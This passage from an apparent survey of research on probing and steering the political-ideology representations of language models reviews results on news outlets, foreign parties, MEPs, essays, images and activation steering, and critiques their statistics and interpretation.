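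Most unrated outlets are less well known, so these odds are probably too high. If the correlation were 0.64, as it was for GPT-4 on the least popular sites, the chance of being right of the median would fall to 77%. Even 77% may be too high, because GPT-4 could decline to rate sites it didn't recognise, while the probe returns a number for any name, even if the model has never encountered the outlet.

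Invented names can help detect this problem. A user could run the prompt with 50 plausible but non-existent names, such as "The Millbrook Courier", to find the range of predictions that unknown outlets receive. If the unrated outlet's prediction falls within that range, it is uninformative and should not count as evidence that the outlet is centrist. A prediction well outside the range suggests which side the outlet is on, unless its name contains a political word or a place with strong political associations.

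The outlet's articles are a better basis for a precise rating than its name. *FrIdéo* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence to score 30 French outlets, then checks the scores against Media Bias Fact Check, which rates 15 of them and whose labels are left out of the model. All six outlets that Media Bias Fact Check places on the right scored higher than all seven it places on the left. A prediction from the outlet's name could be added to such a model, weighted by how well these predictions match the ratings of similarly obscure outlets.

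## Applying the method to other countries' parties and parliaments

Researchers have applied ideology probes outside the United States in two ways. Kim and colleagues took their lawmaker probe, trained only on members of Congress, and used it on the names of parties around the world to test whether the American left–right direction also orders foreign parties. Nourji trained new probes on members of the European Parliament to test whether the activations contain European positions in any direction. A transferred probe can fail where a new one would succeed, because the model may store American and foreign positions along different directions. Both approaches produced lower correlations than for Congress, but for different reasons.

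### How a manifesto becomes a left–right score

No set of roll-call votes covers parties worldwide, so Kim and colleagues used scores from the Manifesto Project, whose coders read parties' election manifestos. Attia and Chudziak (2026) explain in *Knowing Which, Not How Much* that the coders split each manifesto into short statements, assign every statement to a policy category and report the percentage of statements in each category. The standard left–right score adds up the percentages for 13 right-wing categories, such as free markets and law and order, and subtracts those for 13 left-wing ones, such as market regulation and welfare expansion.

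If a manifesto has 1,000 statements, with 300 in right-wing categories and 180 in left-wing ones, its score is 30 − 18 = +12. If the party adds 1,000 statements about protecting the environment, which counts on neither side, the score drops to 15 − 9 = +6, even though the party's other policies haven't changed. *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* (Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011) proposes a logarithmic scale that avoids this. The logarithm of the ratio of right-wing to left-wing statements is about 0.51 for both versions.

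The manifesto score also depends on the choice of categories. A green party that writes mostly about the environment scores near the centre, and a nationalist party that calls for tariffs moves to the left, because support for protectionism is a left-wing category. The score uses the same 26 categories everywhere, whereas *The Left-Right Ideology*, an MZES project at the University of Mannheim, started from the assumption that the meaning of left and right changes between countries and over time. A probe could therefore place a party where most voters would and still not match the party's label.

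### The lawmaker probe on 411 parties

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 411 parties outside the US, using only Llama-2. In the user's turn, they asked for a statement by a lawmaker from a named party in a named country, and they again ended the assistant's turn with "said that". As with news outlets, they averaged the predictions from the 32 attention heads that best predicted US lawmakers' positions. They then compared these averages with the parties' manifesto scores on a scale from −50 to +50.

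The Spearman correlation was 0.531, compared with 0.870 for US lawmakers. It was much higher within New Zealand (0.920), Australia (0.916), Canada (0.883) and the United Kingdom (0.845), but weak or negative in others.

These national figures are much less certain than the overall one, because each covers only a few parties. The Manifesto Project generally codes only parties that won seats, and its current dataset covers 67 countries, so 411 parties would be about six per country. Five invented parties show how unstable a correlation over so few can be:

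| | A | B | C | D | E | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rank, left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Prediction with B and C swapped | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Prediction with A at the wrong end | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In the last row, the probe puts B, C, D and E in the correct order but places A at the wrong end, which reduces the correlation from 1 to 0. With n parties, the same mistake gives a correlation of 1 − 6/(n + 1), which is 0.985 for 411 parties.

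High correlations can also easily arise by chance. Five parties can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.9, so a random order would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time. If the probe worked equally well everywhere, with a true correlation of 0.53, and every country had six parties, about 17% of countries would still show a negative correlation and about 7% would exceed 0.9, by a rough normal approximation. Much of the variation between countries could therefore be noise.

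The published values are also odd for Spearman correlations. If no parties are tied, a Spearman correlation over five parties is a multiple of 0.1, and a value of 0.920 requires at least 18 parties. New Zealand's parliament had five parties after the 2017 election. The national figures may be Pearson correlations, which depend on the distances between parties as well as their order, or the data may include some parties more than once.

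Still, the four countries that Kim and colleagues single out are all mainly English-speaking, and chance alone gives no reason to expect that. Llama-2 was trained mostly on English text, which probably contained more about these countries' parties than about, say, Bulgarian ones. Their politics may also resemble American politics more closely. New Zealand is slight evidence for the language explanation, because the probe did well there even though the country, unlike the United States, elects its parliament by proportional representation and usually has several parties in it.

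The Australian correlation of 0.916 is evidence against the idea that the probe reacts to American political vocabulary in the party's name. Australia's main conservative party is the Liberal Party, so a probe that relied on the American sense of "Liberal" would place it on the left, which is hard to reconcile with such a high correlation.

A better summary would be the average of the correlations within each country. The pooled figure of 0.531 depends not only on how well the probe orders parties within a country but also on how it places countries relative to each other, such as whether it puts Swedish parties in general to the left of Polish ones. With 60 countries of six parties each, the average within-country correlation would have a standard error of about 0.06, small enough for the average to be useful.

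### Expert placements and a second axis

Some of the shortfall probably comes from the manifesto scores. Di Leo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's placements of European parties agreed better with experts than with manifestos. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated that study with newer models in *JEV versus LLMs*. They gave each model pairs of party names, 347,801 pairs in total, asked which party was more right-wing, and turned the answers into a scale for each of nine European election years. The correlation with expert placements, averaged over the eight years that had them, was 0.755 for Qwen3.8-27B, 0.844 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.877 for JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text.

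These figures show that a party's name can be enough for a model to place it well, but they don't show what a probe would achieve. The models are newer than Llama-2, the parties are all European, and Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that the models may partly recall the expert placements, which were public before training. Kim and colleagues' existing predictions for European parties could be compared with the same expert placements without running Llama-2 again.

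A single left–right axis may also be too simple for these parties. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) places Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parties on two axes, one for economic policy and one running from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. In the US, a lawmaker's position on one axis largely predicts their position on the other, so the lawmaker probe can fit its training data without separating the two. It could therefore place a party that wants both a larger welfare state and much less immigration near the middle, even if the model represents both positions correctly. Training a separate probe on each axis would test whether this happens.

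### New probes for the European Parliament

Researchers can use the same kind of score for members of the European Parliament (MEPs) as for members of Congress. Hix, Noury and Roland (2005), in *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament*, applied NOMINATE to more than 12,000 votes by over 2,000 MEPs between 1979 and 2001. They compared the MEPs' positions with independent measures of their national parties' policies, so that they didn't have to interpret the dimensions by judgement alone. The main dimension was the left–right divide familiar from national politics. A weaker dimension reflected both support for European integration and conflict between parties that held office in the EU's other institutions and parties that did not.

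The scores have limits that DW-NOMINATE scores don't have. Only about a third of the Parliament's votes were roll calls, and the rest left no record of how each MEP voted. MEPs also answer both to the national party that chooses them as candidates and to a European party group, such as the Socialists, that tells them how to vote. An MEP's score therefore reflects the group's discipline as well as personal or national positions.

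Nourji used the scores of 695 MEPs from 15 countries who served between July 1999 and May 2004. The method was the same as for Congress, except that the prompt used "a politician in the European Parliament" as the description and 1999 as the year. The last column of the table comes from the formula ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r, which assumes the probe separates the US parties perfectly.

| Model | MEPs, best head | Training minus held-out, MEPs | Congresses of 1999–2005 | Estimated within-party correlation, 116th Congress |
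|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.415 | 0.133 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.667 | 0.075 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.458 | 0.169 | 0.798–0.813 | 0.33 |

If scores and predictions roughly follow a joint normal distribution, Llama-2's probe puts two random MEPs in the right order about 64% of the time and Llama-3.1's about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the lowest correlation is far above the 0.13 or so that the best of 1,024 uninformative attention heads would reach by chance with this many people.

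The difference between the results for Congress and the European Parliament is smaller than it looks, because a lawmaker's party alone gives a correlation of at least 0.75 in Congress, and no single fact about an MEP is as easy to learn or as informative. When the gap between the US parties is left out, the probes for Llama-2 order MEPs about as well as they order members of one US party, and the probes for the other two models order MEPs better. This comparison favors the European results, because MEPs range from communists to nationalists, a much wider range than one US party covers. The correlation within each European party group would be a closer equivalent, but Nourji does not report it.

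### Why MEPs are harder to place

The age of the data is probably not the main cause of the weaker results for the MEPs. Their term ended in 2004, about 18 years before Llama-2's training data did, but probes for the Congresses of the same years did almost as well as those for the 116th. Age could still matter in combination with obscurity, because people continue to write about many members of Congress from 1999, while an MEP who left office in 2004 may hardly appear in recent text.

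Errors in the scores also cannot explain most of the shortfall for Llama-2 and Qwen. All three models had to predict the same scores for the same names, and Llama-3.1 reached a correlation of 0.667, so the scores allow a correlation at least that high. The other two models' correlations are 0.21 to 0.25 lower for reasons specific to those models.

The gaps between training and held-out results are larger than the 0.010 to 0.023 found for the 116th Congress, but this doesn't identify a cause either, because anything that weakens the signal would widen them. A probe with 128 weights always fits some noise, and noise makes up more of the fit when the activations contain less information about the scores.

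The most plausible explanation is that the models learned little about many MEPs. Nourji points out that MEPs probably appear in English text less often than members of Congress do, and that much of the writing about them is in other languages. Broader multilingual training might explain Llama-3.1's lead, although Qwen-2.5's training was similarly broad and its probe did much worse.

Nourji also suggests that the Parliament's left–right dimension may not match the American axis that dominates the training data. This mismatch would be a serious problem for a transferred probe, but it is less serious here because the new probes could use any direction in the activations. It would affect them only if the models had never learned to distinguish MEPs along the European dimension.

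A cue that barely exists in Congress may even inflate the European results. Names such as Jensen, Papadopoulos or Rossi suggest a nationality, and the national delegations differ in their political balance. A probe could thus beat chance by predicting each country's average score. The data file that Hix and Noury publish lists every MEP's country, national party and party group, which makes several checks possible:

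- Shuffle the scores among MEPs from the same country and refit the probes. Any correlation that remains above chance comes from nationality.
- Compare British and Irish MEPs with the rest. If English coverage matters, the probe should order them better, although Britain had only 87 seats and the standard error would be about 0.11.
- Add the national party to the prompt. A large improvement would mean that the model knows where the parties stand but not who belongs to them.
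- Train on 14 countries and test on the fifteenth, to see whether the same direction works across national borders.

Repeating the study on a newer Parliament requires checking what the scores measure. According to *Ideology in times of crisis*, which analysed votes from 2004 to 2019, support for the EU overtook left–right as the main dividing line in 2014. A probe trained on the first dimension of later votes might therefore learn to separate supporters of the EU from its opponents, and a low correlation with the American probe would then be the correct result.

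### Shared heads without a shared direction

The heads that predict best for Congress also tend to predict best for the European Parliament. Nourji ranked all the heads by their correlations in each setting, and the rankings for the 116th Congress and the MEPs correlated at 0.85 in Llama-2, 0.92 in Llama-3.1 and 0.88 in Qwen-2.5. Comparisons with the name-only control, in which the model had to reverse the letters of US politicians' names, gave lower correlations of 0.48 to 0.62.

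This overlap is real, but a coarse similarity between the rankings could produce it. Two rankings correlate at 0.89 if they sort the heads into the same three equal bands but order them randomly within each band (1 − 1/k² with k = 3, from the section on layers). Rankings that both place heads in early layers low and heads in middle layers high would come close to this. The lower figures for the name-only control are also hard to interpret, because its prompt differs in other ways besides leaving out politics.

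A shared head also need not mean a shared direction. Take a head with two numbers, in which US lawmakers differ along the first and MEPs along the second:

| | Activation | US probe (1, 0) | European probe (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Republican | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Left-wing MEP | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| Right-wing MEP | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

This head would rank at the top in both settings, but a probe trained on one group would be useless on the other. A real head has 128 numbers, so it has far more room for separate directions.

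Nourji describes the finding as a partially shared structure and doesn't claim a common mechanism. The missing experiment is to apply the probes trained on Congress to the MEPs, and the European probes to Congress, without retraining either set. This would be simple because the activations for both legislatures already exist. If the US probes scored close to 0.667 on the MEPs in Llama-3.1, the two directions would largely overlap. Comparing the weight vectors would be less informative, since two probes can read the same feature with different weights. Kim and colleagues' results for parties make some overlap likely, at least in English-speaking countries.

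In systems with many parties, researchers can also describe ideology without using a single scale. Kim and colleagues suggest treating ideologies there as mixtures of more than two extreme types. *Reading Between the Tokens* takes a related approach, using a separate probe for each party in Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and the US. The training data come from online questionnaires that match voters with parties, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, and include the parties' own positions. The probes helped to locate model components that make each party's name a more likely output. When the researchers described invented voters to the models, the activity of those components often matched election surveys better than the models' own answers did. However, this approach doesn't produce a common scale for comparing, for example, a German party with a Canadian one.

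### Knowing the order but not the amount

All the correlations above measure order. Evidence from Japan and South Korea suggests that language models may order parties correctly without getting the distances between them right. Attia and Chudziak asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, how much four parties in each country emphasised issues such as the military or market regulation, and checked the answers against the Manifesto Project's percentages. They did not use probes or study left–right positions.

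They asked about the same facts in two ways. In one, the model compared all four parties and named those that emphasized an issue most and least. In the other, it rated a single party's emphasis on an issue at one of four levels, from "not a stated priority" (under 1% of the manifesto) to a core priority (over 10%).

| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
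| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Give one party's exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Give the level to within one step | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models did better than a fixed answer when comparing parties, but worse than a fixed answer when placing a single party. Their placements were systematically too high, rating an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time when the manifestos supported this in only 33.7% of cases. Because the errors mostly went in one direction, the placements could still be used to rank parties. In the 36 cases where the placements put one party above the others, that party was the correct answer 52.8% of the time. Direct comparisons were correct in 60.0% of the same cases, which was not a significant difference.

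When Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels into the prompt, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale. They think missing knowledge is the likely cause of the low accuracy, since people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another but rarely give a percentage. They also acknowledge that a model might represent a rough estimate of the amount but fail to convert it into one of the four levels.

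A probe could help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could train one on the manifesto percentages for a single issue in many countries, then predict the percentages for parties in countries left out of the training data. The predictions should be scored with R², because Spearman's correlation measures only the order, and compared with a baseline that always predicts the average percentage for that issue. If the probe clearly beat the baseline, the activations would contain information about amounts that is missing from the models' answers. If it ordered the parties well but did not beat the baseline, that would support the explanation that the models lack this knowledge. The parties would have to be fairly prominent, because Attia and Chudziak found in a pilot study that models' knowledge of minor parties was unreliable however they asked.

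## Testing the probe on text and images, and by changing activations

The tests so far applied probes mainly to names. The same trained probes can also score an essay as the model writes it, or a photograph as the model processes it. Both tests only read the activations, so they don't show whether the model uses the information. To find out, researchers change the activations along the probe direction and check whether the output changes.

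### Scoring an essay token by token

A model computes new activations for every token it generates. Kim and colleagues take the weights θ that they fitted to lawmakers' scores at one attention head, record that head's activation x at token t of an essay, and calculate

reading at token t = θ·x(t)

The probe is not retrained. As with lawmakers, negative readings count as liberal and positive ones as conservative. Attention carries information forward, so a token's reading also depends on the preceding text. Even a word like "country" can therefore get a clearly liberal or conservative reading.

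The two printed examples are essays by Mistral, scored at head 1 in layer 16, the model's second-best head for predicting lawmakers' positions. In the immigration essay, scores were liberal for supporters' arguments that immigration benefits the country and conservative for opponents' worries. In the abortion essay, they were liberal for the claim that a woman may make decisions about her own body and conservative for the description of abortion as ending a human life.

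Sentences have no published scores, so these readings suggest that the probe has learned more than a list of lawmakers. But Kim and colleagues selected the examples and left a systematic evaluation to future work. Hu and colleagues' left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same headlines would suit such an evaluation. A researcher could compare the lawmaker probe's AUC on these statements with that of a simple count of partisan phrases such as "pro-life".

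### Why a reading of zero may not mean neutral

Kim and colleagues also had each model write 90 essays, using ten prompts for each of nine divisive issues. The prompts asked for things like an overview or a summary of the debate, without suggesting a viewpoint. The probe readings come from the 96 attention heads that best predicted lawmakers' scores.

| Model | Mean reading | Standard deviation | Mean divided by standard deviation |
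|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.054 | 0.349 | 0.15 |
| Vicuna | 0.048 | 0.356 | 0.13 |
| Mistral | 0.143 | 0.649 | 0.22 |

Kim and colleagues describe Mistral as slightly more right-leaning than the other two models, with about twice the diversity of perspectives. A difference in units could explain part of this. Mistral's mean is almost three times Llama-2's, but only about one and a half times as large relative to the spread. Lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores must lie between −1 and +1. If the readings are roughly normally distributed, about 13% of Mistral's fall outside that range, so they don't translate directly into DW-NOMINATE positions.

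Taken at face value, all three models lean slightly conservative. But in the steering experiment described below, the statements they wrote without steering were rated on the liberal side of the midpoint for all three models. GPT-4o did the rating, and on a sample of 21 essays its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of a politically mixed group of ten people (intraclass correlation of 0.91).

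Differences between the prompts could explain the contrast. The statements started with "I believe that", which invites an opinion, while most of the essay prompts called for a description. Rating the 90 essays would show whether they lean left, right or neither. Until someone does this, there is no evidence that a reading of zero corresponds to neutral text.

The readings may also be offset, because Kim and colleagues fitted the weights to activations at the word "that" in one kind of prompt, and their probe has no constant to adjust for other kinds of text. For example, if writing an essay adds (1, 2) to every activation, whatever the essay's politics, then every reading from the earlier toy probe with weights (−0.4, 0.3) rises by 1 × (−0.4) + 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. A mildly liberal passage at −0.1 would then get a reading of +0.1.

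*The Neutral Mask* provides a second example. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the openings of 84 sentences, on topics from abortion and the Vietnam War to cooking a steak, and projected the layer-18 activations onto the partisan direction from the tweet probe. The scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388 and averaged 0.169, on the Republican side. Yet the model completed the political prompts with balanced summaries of different views. The average is also higher than the 0.080 for tweets by Republican members of Congress. These openings are unlikely to be more Republican than Republicans' own tweets, so much of the 0.169 probably reflects the kind of text rather than its partisanship.

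A user can estimate the offset by averaging the probe's scores on balanced texts of the same kind and length, then subtract it from the score of the text being measured. Comparing passages within one essay is safer than treating each score as an absolute position, because much of the offset cancels out.

### Described views and the model's own

Even a well-calibrated reading could reflect a view that the text describes without endorsing. The excerpt from Mistral's immigration essay presents supporters' arguments and then opponents' without taking a side, and the readings change with the side being described.

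The training data make this likely. Every prompt asked for a statement by a named politician, so the probe learned to predict the position of someone the model was about to quote. It was not trained to distinguish between quoting a view and holding it.

Classifiers that work on text alone have the same problem. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, portray US politicians. It finds that Grokipedia pushes liberals to the left and conservatives to the right, but warns that its classifier "cannot tell taking sides from describing positions". In Wikipedia too, measured slant follows politicians' positions (slope 0.210), which the paper attributes to the articles describing those positions.

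Averaging the probe's readings over an essay doesn't solve the problem. If 60 tokens have readings of −0.4 and 40 have readings of +0.4, the average is −0.08, which is on the liberal side, even if those 60 tokens describe liberal arguments that the writer goes on to reject.

A direct test would use sentences in which the described view and the writer's view differ:

| Sentence | View described | Writer's view |
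|---|---|---|
| Immigration helps the economy. | Liberal | Liberal |
| Supporters say that immigration helps the economy. | Liberal | None given |
| Supporters wrongly say that immigration helps the economy. | Liberal | Conservative |
| Opponents wrongly say that immigration hurts the economy. | Conservative | Liberal |

All four end in the same word, so a researcher can compare the probe's readings at that word. If the readings match the middle column across many such sets, the probe is useful for finding which side an essay presents, but it can't establish which side the model favours.

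### Portraits, tweeted images and stock photographs

Qwen3-VL, the model Zhang's thesis tests, accepts images as well as text. It divides an image into patches and converts them into vectors of the same length as its text vectors. The same layers then process both, so a probe trained on politicians' names can also score the image tokens. Zhang asked the model to describe each image in one sentence, scored every image token with the best heads from the text probe, and averaged the scores over the image.

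These averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with DW-NOMINATE for 550 official portraits of members of the 116th Congress. Zhang also tested 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter since 2017, including graphics, memes and pictures of rallies. The scores, averaged by member, had a correlation of 0.58 with DW-NOMINATE.

Guessing each member's party would be enough to produce such values. Under the assumptions used earlier for the party-only baseline, party has a correlation of about 0.95 with DW-NOMINATE. For parties of equal size, a guess that is right with probability p, and equally often for both parties, has a correlation of 2p − 1 with the true party, so

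r = 0.95 × (2p − 1)

Guessing party alone would produce an r of 0.54 if the guesses were right for 78% of portraits, and an r of 0.58 if they were right for 81% of members. Correlations within each party would show whether the scores contain any information beyond party.

The model could also identify a politician's party by recognising the person. Members of Congress are public figures, and the largest difference between the parties' portraits was near eye level, which is consistent with face recognition. Zhang accepts this possibility but still considers the result informative, because it would mean that a face and a name lead to the same direction in the activations. That is a fair point about how the model organises its knowledge of politicians, but the result would not show that the model can infer ideology from appearance.

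Appearance could contribute to the correlation even if the model doesn't recognize the politician. Gender alone would give a correlation of about 0.3, by the same reasoning as for names, and it is usually easier to see in a portrait than to infer from a name. The tweeted images have further cues, since they can show the member's face or a slogan that the model can read.

Several changes to the data would help separate these explanations:

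- Use portraits of state legislators whom the model cannot name when asked.
- Blur the faces in the congressional portraits and see how much of the correlation remains.
- Remove tweeted images that contain faces or readable text.
- Compare men with men and women with women, within each party.

Zhang then applied the probe to 25,000 photographs from the website Unsplash. Photographs of city crowds, Pride imagery and public transport tended to score as liberal, and those of cattle, cowboys and petrol stations as conservative. These associations are plausible, but the photographs have no ideology scores to check them against, and Zhang presents the associations as hypotheses for further work.

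### Adding the probe direction to the activations

All these results are correlations. Kim and colleagues also changed the activations while the model was writing. At each selected head and every generated token, they replaced x with

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the probe's weight vector and σ is an estimate of the standard deviation of that head's activations. The researcher chooses α, which is positive for steering towards the conservative side and negative for the liberal side. The change in the probe's own reading follows directly:

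θ·x′ = θ·x + ασ|θ|²

where |θ|² is the sum of the squared weights. For the invented politician Adams, with activation (2, 1) and weights (−0.4, 0.3), setting σ = 1 and α = 2 adds (−0.8, 0.6). The activation becomes (1.2, 1.6), and the reading rises from −0.5 to 0.

The formula guarantees that the reading changes, so the experiment tests whether the text changes too. Kim and colleagues asked the models for statements on the same nine issues, using seven values of α from −30 to 30 and varying the number of steered heads in six settings from 16 to 96. This gave 378 statements per model, which GPT-4o rated on a seven-point scale.

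The correlation between α and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. These figures cover only the statements generated with 64, 80 or 96 steered heads, and steering fewer heads had less effect. The correlation was positive for all nine issues, strongest for immigration and abortion and weakest for free speech and trust in science.

Kim and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 is more sensitive to the intervention, but the same α can change activations more in one model than in another. The formula doesn't scale θ to a fixed length, so the size of the change depends on the size of the probe's weights. It would be fairer to compare models when their activations are changed by the same proportion of their length.

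The rating scale in the appendix also conflicts with the reported results. In the printed prompt, 1 means strongly conservative and 7 strongly liberal, but the results treat higher ratings as more conservative. The sample texts show that steering to the right made the text more conservative, whereas the positive correlations would mean the opposite on the printed scale. At α = 20, Llama-2 wrote that immigration should be based on merit and that marriage is between a man and a woman. At α = −20, it wrote about systemic injustice and immigrants' rights. Without steering, it called same-sex marriage a fundamental human right, which fits the liberal rating of unsteered text. The researchers probably reversed the ratings before analysing them or printed the wrong version of the prompt.

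Steering also worked on events after Llama-2's training data ended. Kim and colleagues added neutral facts about a 2024 nuclear energy law and the 2023 United Auto Workers strike to the prompts. The correlations were 0.479 and 0.470, with 21 texts for each event, so the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.05 to 0.75. The model praised the nuclear law's benefits to the climate and marginalised communities when steered left, and stressed energy security and dependence on Russia and China when steered right. It cannot have copied these opinions from texts about the events, though it could have applied familiar arguments about energy and unions.

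### Effective layers and the limit on strength

Heads that predict ideology well don't always affect the text the model generates. In Llama-2, the correlation between α and rated slant was 0.540 for interventions before layer 22 and −0.022 from layer 22 on. The later group includes head 5 in layer 26, one of the ten best predictors. This is the study's clearest evidence that accurate prediction doesn't show that the model uses the information. The comparison of layers is fair only if both groups contained similar numbers of heads, because steering more heads has a larger effect.

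When the intervention was stronger than α = ±30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of each model's responses coherent. At α = −50, Mistral repeated the phrase "are not able to work" over and over. Even at α = 20, one statement by Llama-2 contradicted itself, first supporting marriage regardless of sexual orientation and then rejecting same-sex marriage.

A random vector of the same length would be a useful control. If it reduced coherence just as much but left the slant unchanged, the political effect would come from the probe's direction and not from large changes to the activations in general.

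### Judging bias and simulating votes

Writing a conservative statement is similar to the task used to train the probe. Zhang's 2025 paper tested whether the same kind of intervention changes other political behaviour. GPT-4o mini wrote 240 one-sentence policy statements in the voices of 40 lawmakers. Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 then classified each statement as liberal, conservative or neutral while Zhang steered their activations.

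With 32 steered heads, Llama-2 labelled most statements conservative at α = −30 and most of the same statements liberal at α = 30. Zhang's interpretation is that steering moves the model's own position, so that everything looks further to the other side. The table gives the correlation between α and the average label for different numbers of steered heads:

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
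|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

According to the paper, a negative correlation means that steering left produced more conservative labels. This conflicts with its stated coding of liberal as +2 and conservative as −2, under which Llama-2's labels would give a positive correlation. The coding was presumably the reverse, which doesn't affect comparisons between models as long as it was the same throughout.

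The correlation for Llama-3.1 changes sign twice, from positive to negative at 32 heads and back to positive at 64. For Qwen, it is positive only at 16 heads. Each correlation is based on just seven averages, one per value of α, so it would need to exceed about 0.75 in size to be significant at the 5% level. Within each model, all the significant correlations have the same sign, so the sign changes could be noise. The opposite behaviour of Llama-3.1 is harder to explain as noise.

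Zhang suggests that Llama-3.1 represents its own ideology and the bias of a text along the same direction. A simpler explanation might be that steering left makes the model more likely to output the word "liberal", regardless of the statement. One could test this by replacing the two labels with arbitrary letters and swapping which letter stands for which label in half the prompts.

The correlations don't measure the size of an effect either. If the average label moved by only 0.01 at each step, the correlation would still be 1.

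Steering worked much less well on votes. Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether that person would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Zhang limited α to ±20 because ±30 often produced unreadable answers. With the liberal persona, the models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, steering to the right made Llama-2 more likely to choose Biden, while Llama-3.1 moved in the expected direction. The 2025 paper describes Qwen as largely unresponsive, but the later thesis describes a modest and inconsistent shift to the right.

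Steering could not move the liberal persona further left, but steering right should still have been able to change its vote. Zhang considers several explanations. Votes may depend on the model's associations with each candidate as well as on ideology, training for socially acceptable answers may favour Biden, or the persona instruction may fix the model's position before the intervention can move it. Removing the persona, or using invented candidates with opposing platforms, would help distinguish between these explanations.

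In a third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the statements in neutral language. Steering left added phrases such as "systemic oppression", and steering right produced more conservative but sometimes incoherent versions. Steering could therefore override the instruction to be neutral.

The thesis extends steering to Janus-Pro, which generates images as sequences of tokens. For the prompt "A politician", steering left gave softer facial expressions and steering right gave stiffer poses. For "Hillary Clinton", α = −100 produced a high-collared Zhongshan suit and a surrounding crowd, while α = 100 produced a black leather jacket and darker colours. These clothes don't match positions found in Congress, so steering this strong probably goes beyond what the probe learned. The thesis shows individual images without systematic ratings, and it would take a larger sample to separate steering effects from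 ordinary variation.

Other attempts to steer models' political responses have been more consistent within one task. Gurgurov and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1's answers to a political questionnaire in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the English prompt. In other languages, the intervention made the model more likely to refuse to give a valid answer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that directions are easier to steer along when they separate the two classes of training examples more clearly. This doesn't guarantee reliable steering, since Llama-3.1 had the highest probe correlation in Nourji's comparison but behaved erratically in Zhang's tests.

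### Removing the partisan direction

Tam's *The Amplifying Mirror* uses the direction from the tweet probe to change the residual stream at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. On 150 prompts, Tam pushed the activations left or right by 15% to 30% of their length. Steering left produced the claim that "Medicare for All" would provide a more equitable system, while steering right produced the claim that the policy was a nightmare for taxpayers, supported by an invented quotation from a Republican congressman. Steering also changed which people the outputs cited, and some attributed invented statements to Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci. It hardly changed answers about which car to buy or how to power a home.

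Tam also removed the partisan component, a procedure called ablation. For a direction ω of length one, it replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (h·ω)ω

so that its projection onto ω becomes zero. If the direction carried all of the model's partisanship, the output should become neutral. The results were uneven:

| Start of the prompt | Completion after ablation |
|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders represents | A plain biographical description |
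| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Benefits for workers and costs for businesses |
| Medicare for All would | A step back for patients and doctors |
| Repealing Obamacare would | A public health crisis |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A disaster for democracy, under an invented byline |

Tam describes the last two as left-leaning, but opposition to enlarging the court is more typical of Republicans. Steering also gave inconsistent results on this prompt. Steering left produced a response opposed to enlarging the court, while steering right produced one that first called enlargement a power grab by Trump and then said that a law adding seats would be constitutional.

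Tam offers three explanations for the remaining slant. It may be spread through the model's weights, it may occupy more than one direction, or later layers may rebuild it from information that the ablation left behind. The offset in the readings may be a fourth explanation. Ordinary prompts in this model average 0.169 on the partisan direction, so setting the projection to zero moves nearly all of them towards the Democratic side. Setting the projection to the average for balanced text would remove partisanship better.

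Retraining probes after the ablation would help distinguish Tam's explanations. If a new probe at layer 18 still separates the parties, other directions contain the same information. If the layer 18 probe fails but one at layer 25 works, later layers have rebuilt the signal. If probes fail at every later layer too and the completions still lean one way, the slant probably doesn't depend on the partisan information that these probes detect.

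### What a successful intervention adds

Successful steering shows that later parts of the model respond to changes along the probe direction in ways that affect political content. A probe result alone cannot show this, as the late heads in Llama-2 illustrate. Successful steering also makes it less likely that the probe found only a chance pattern among 552 names.

A successful intervention doesn't show that the model normally uses the probe's direction. The intervention can create activations that ordinary text never produces, and the model might respond to those but rely on something else when it processes ordinary text. It also doesn't show that the direction represents ideology alone. Party, style and preferred sources could all change together, as they did in Tam's examples.

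Smaller, more natural changes would be more informative. A researcher could run the prompts for Rand Paul and Elizabeth Warren, swap only their projections onto the probe direction, and let the model write both statements. This would keep the changed values within the range found in real prompts. If Paul's statement moved towards Warren's positions but kept his usual topics, that would be good evidence that the model uses the direction to determine which views it expresses. If nothing changed, the success of larger interventions would be weak evidence that the model normally uses the direction this way.

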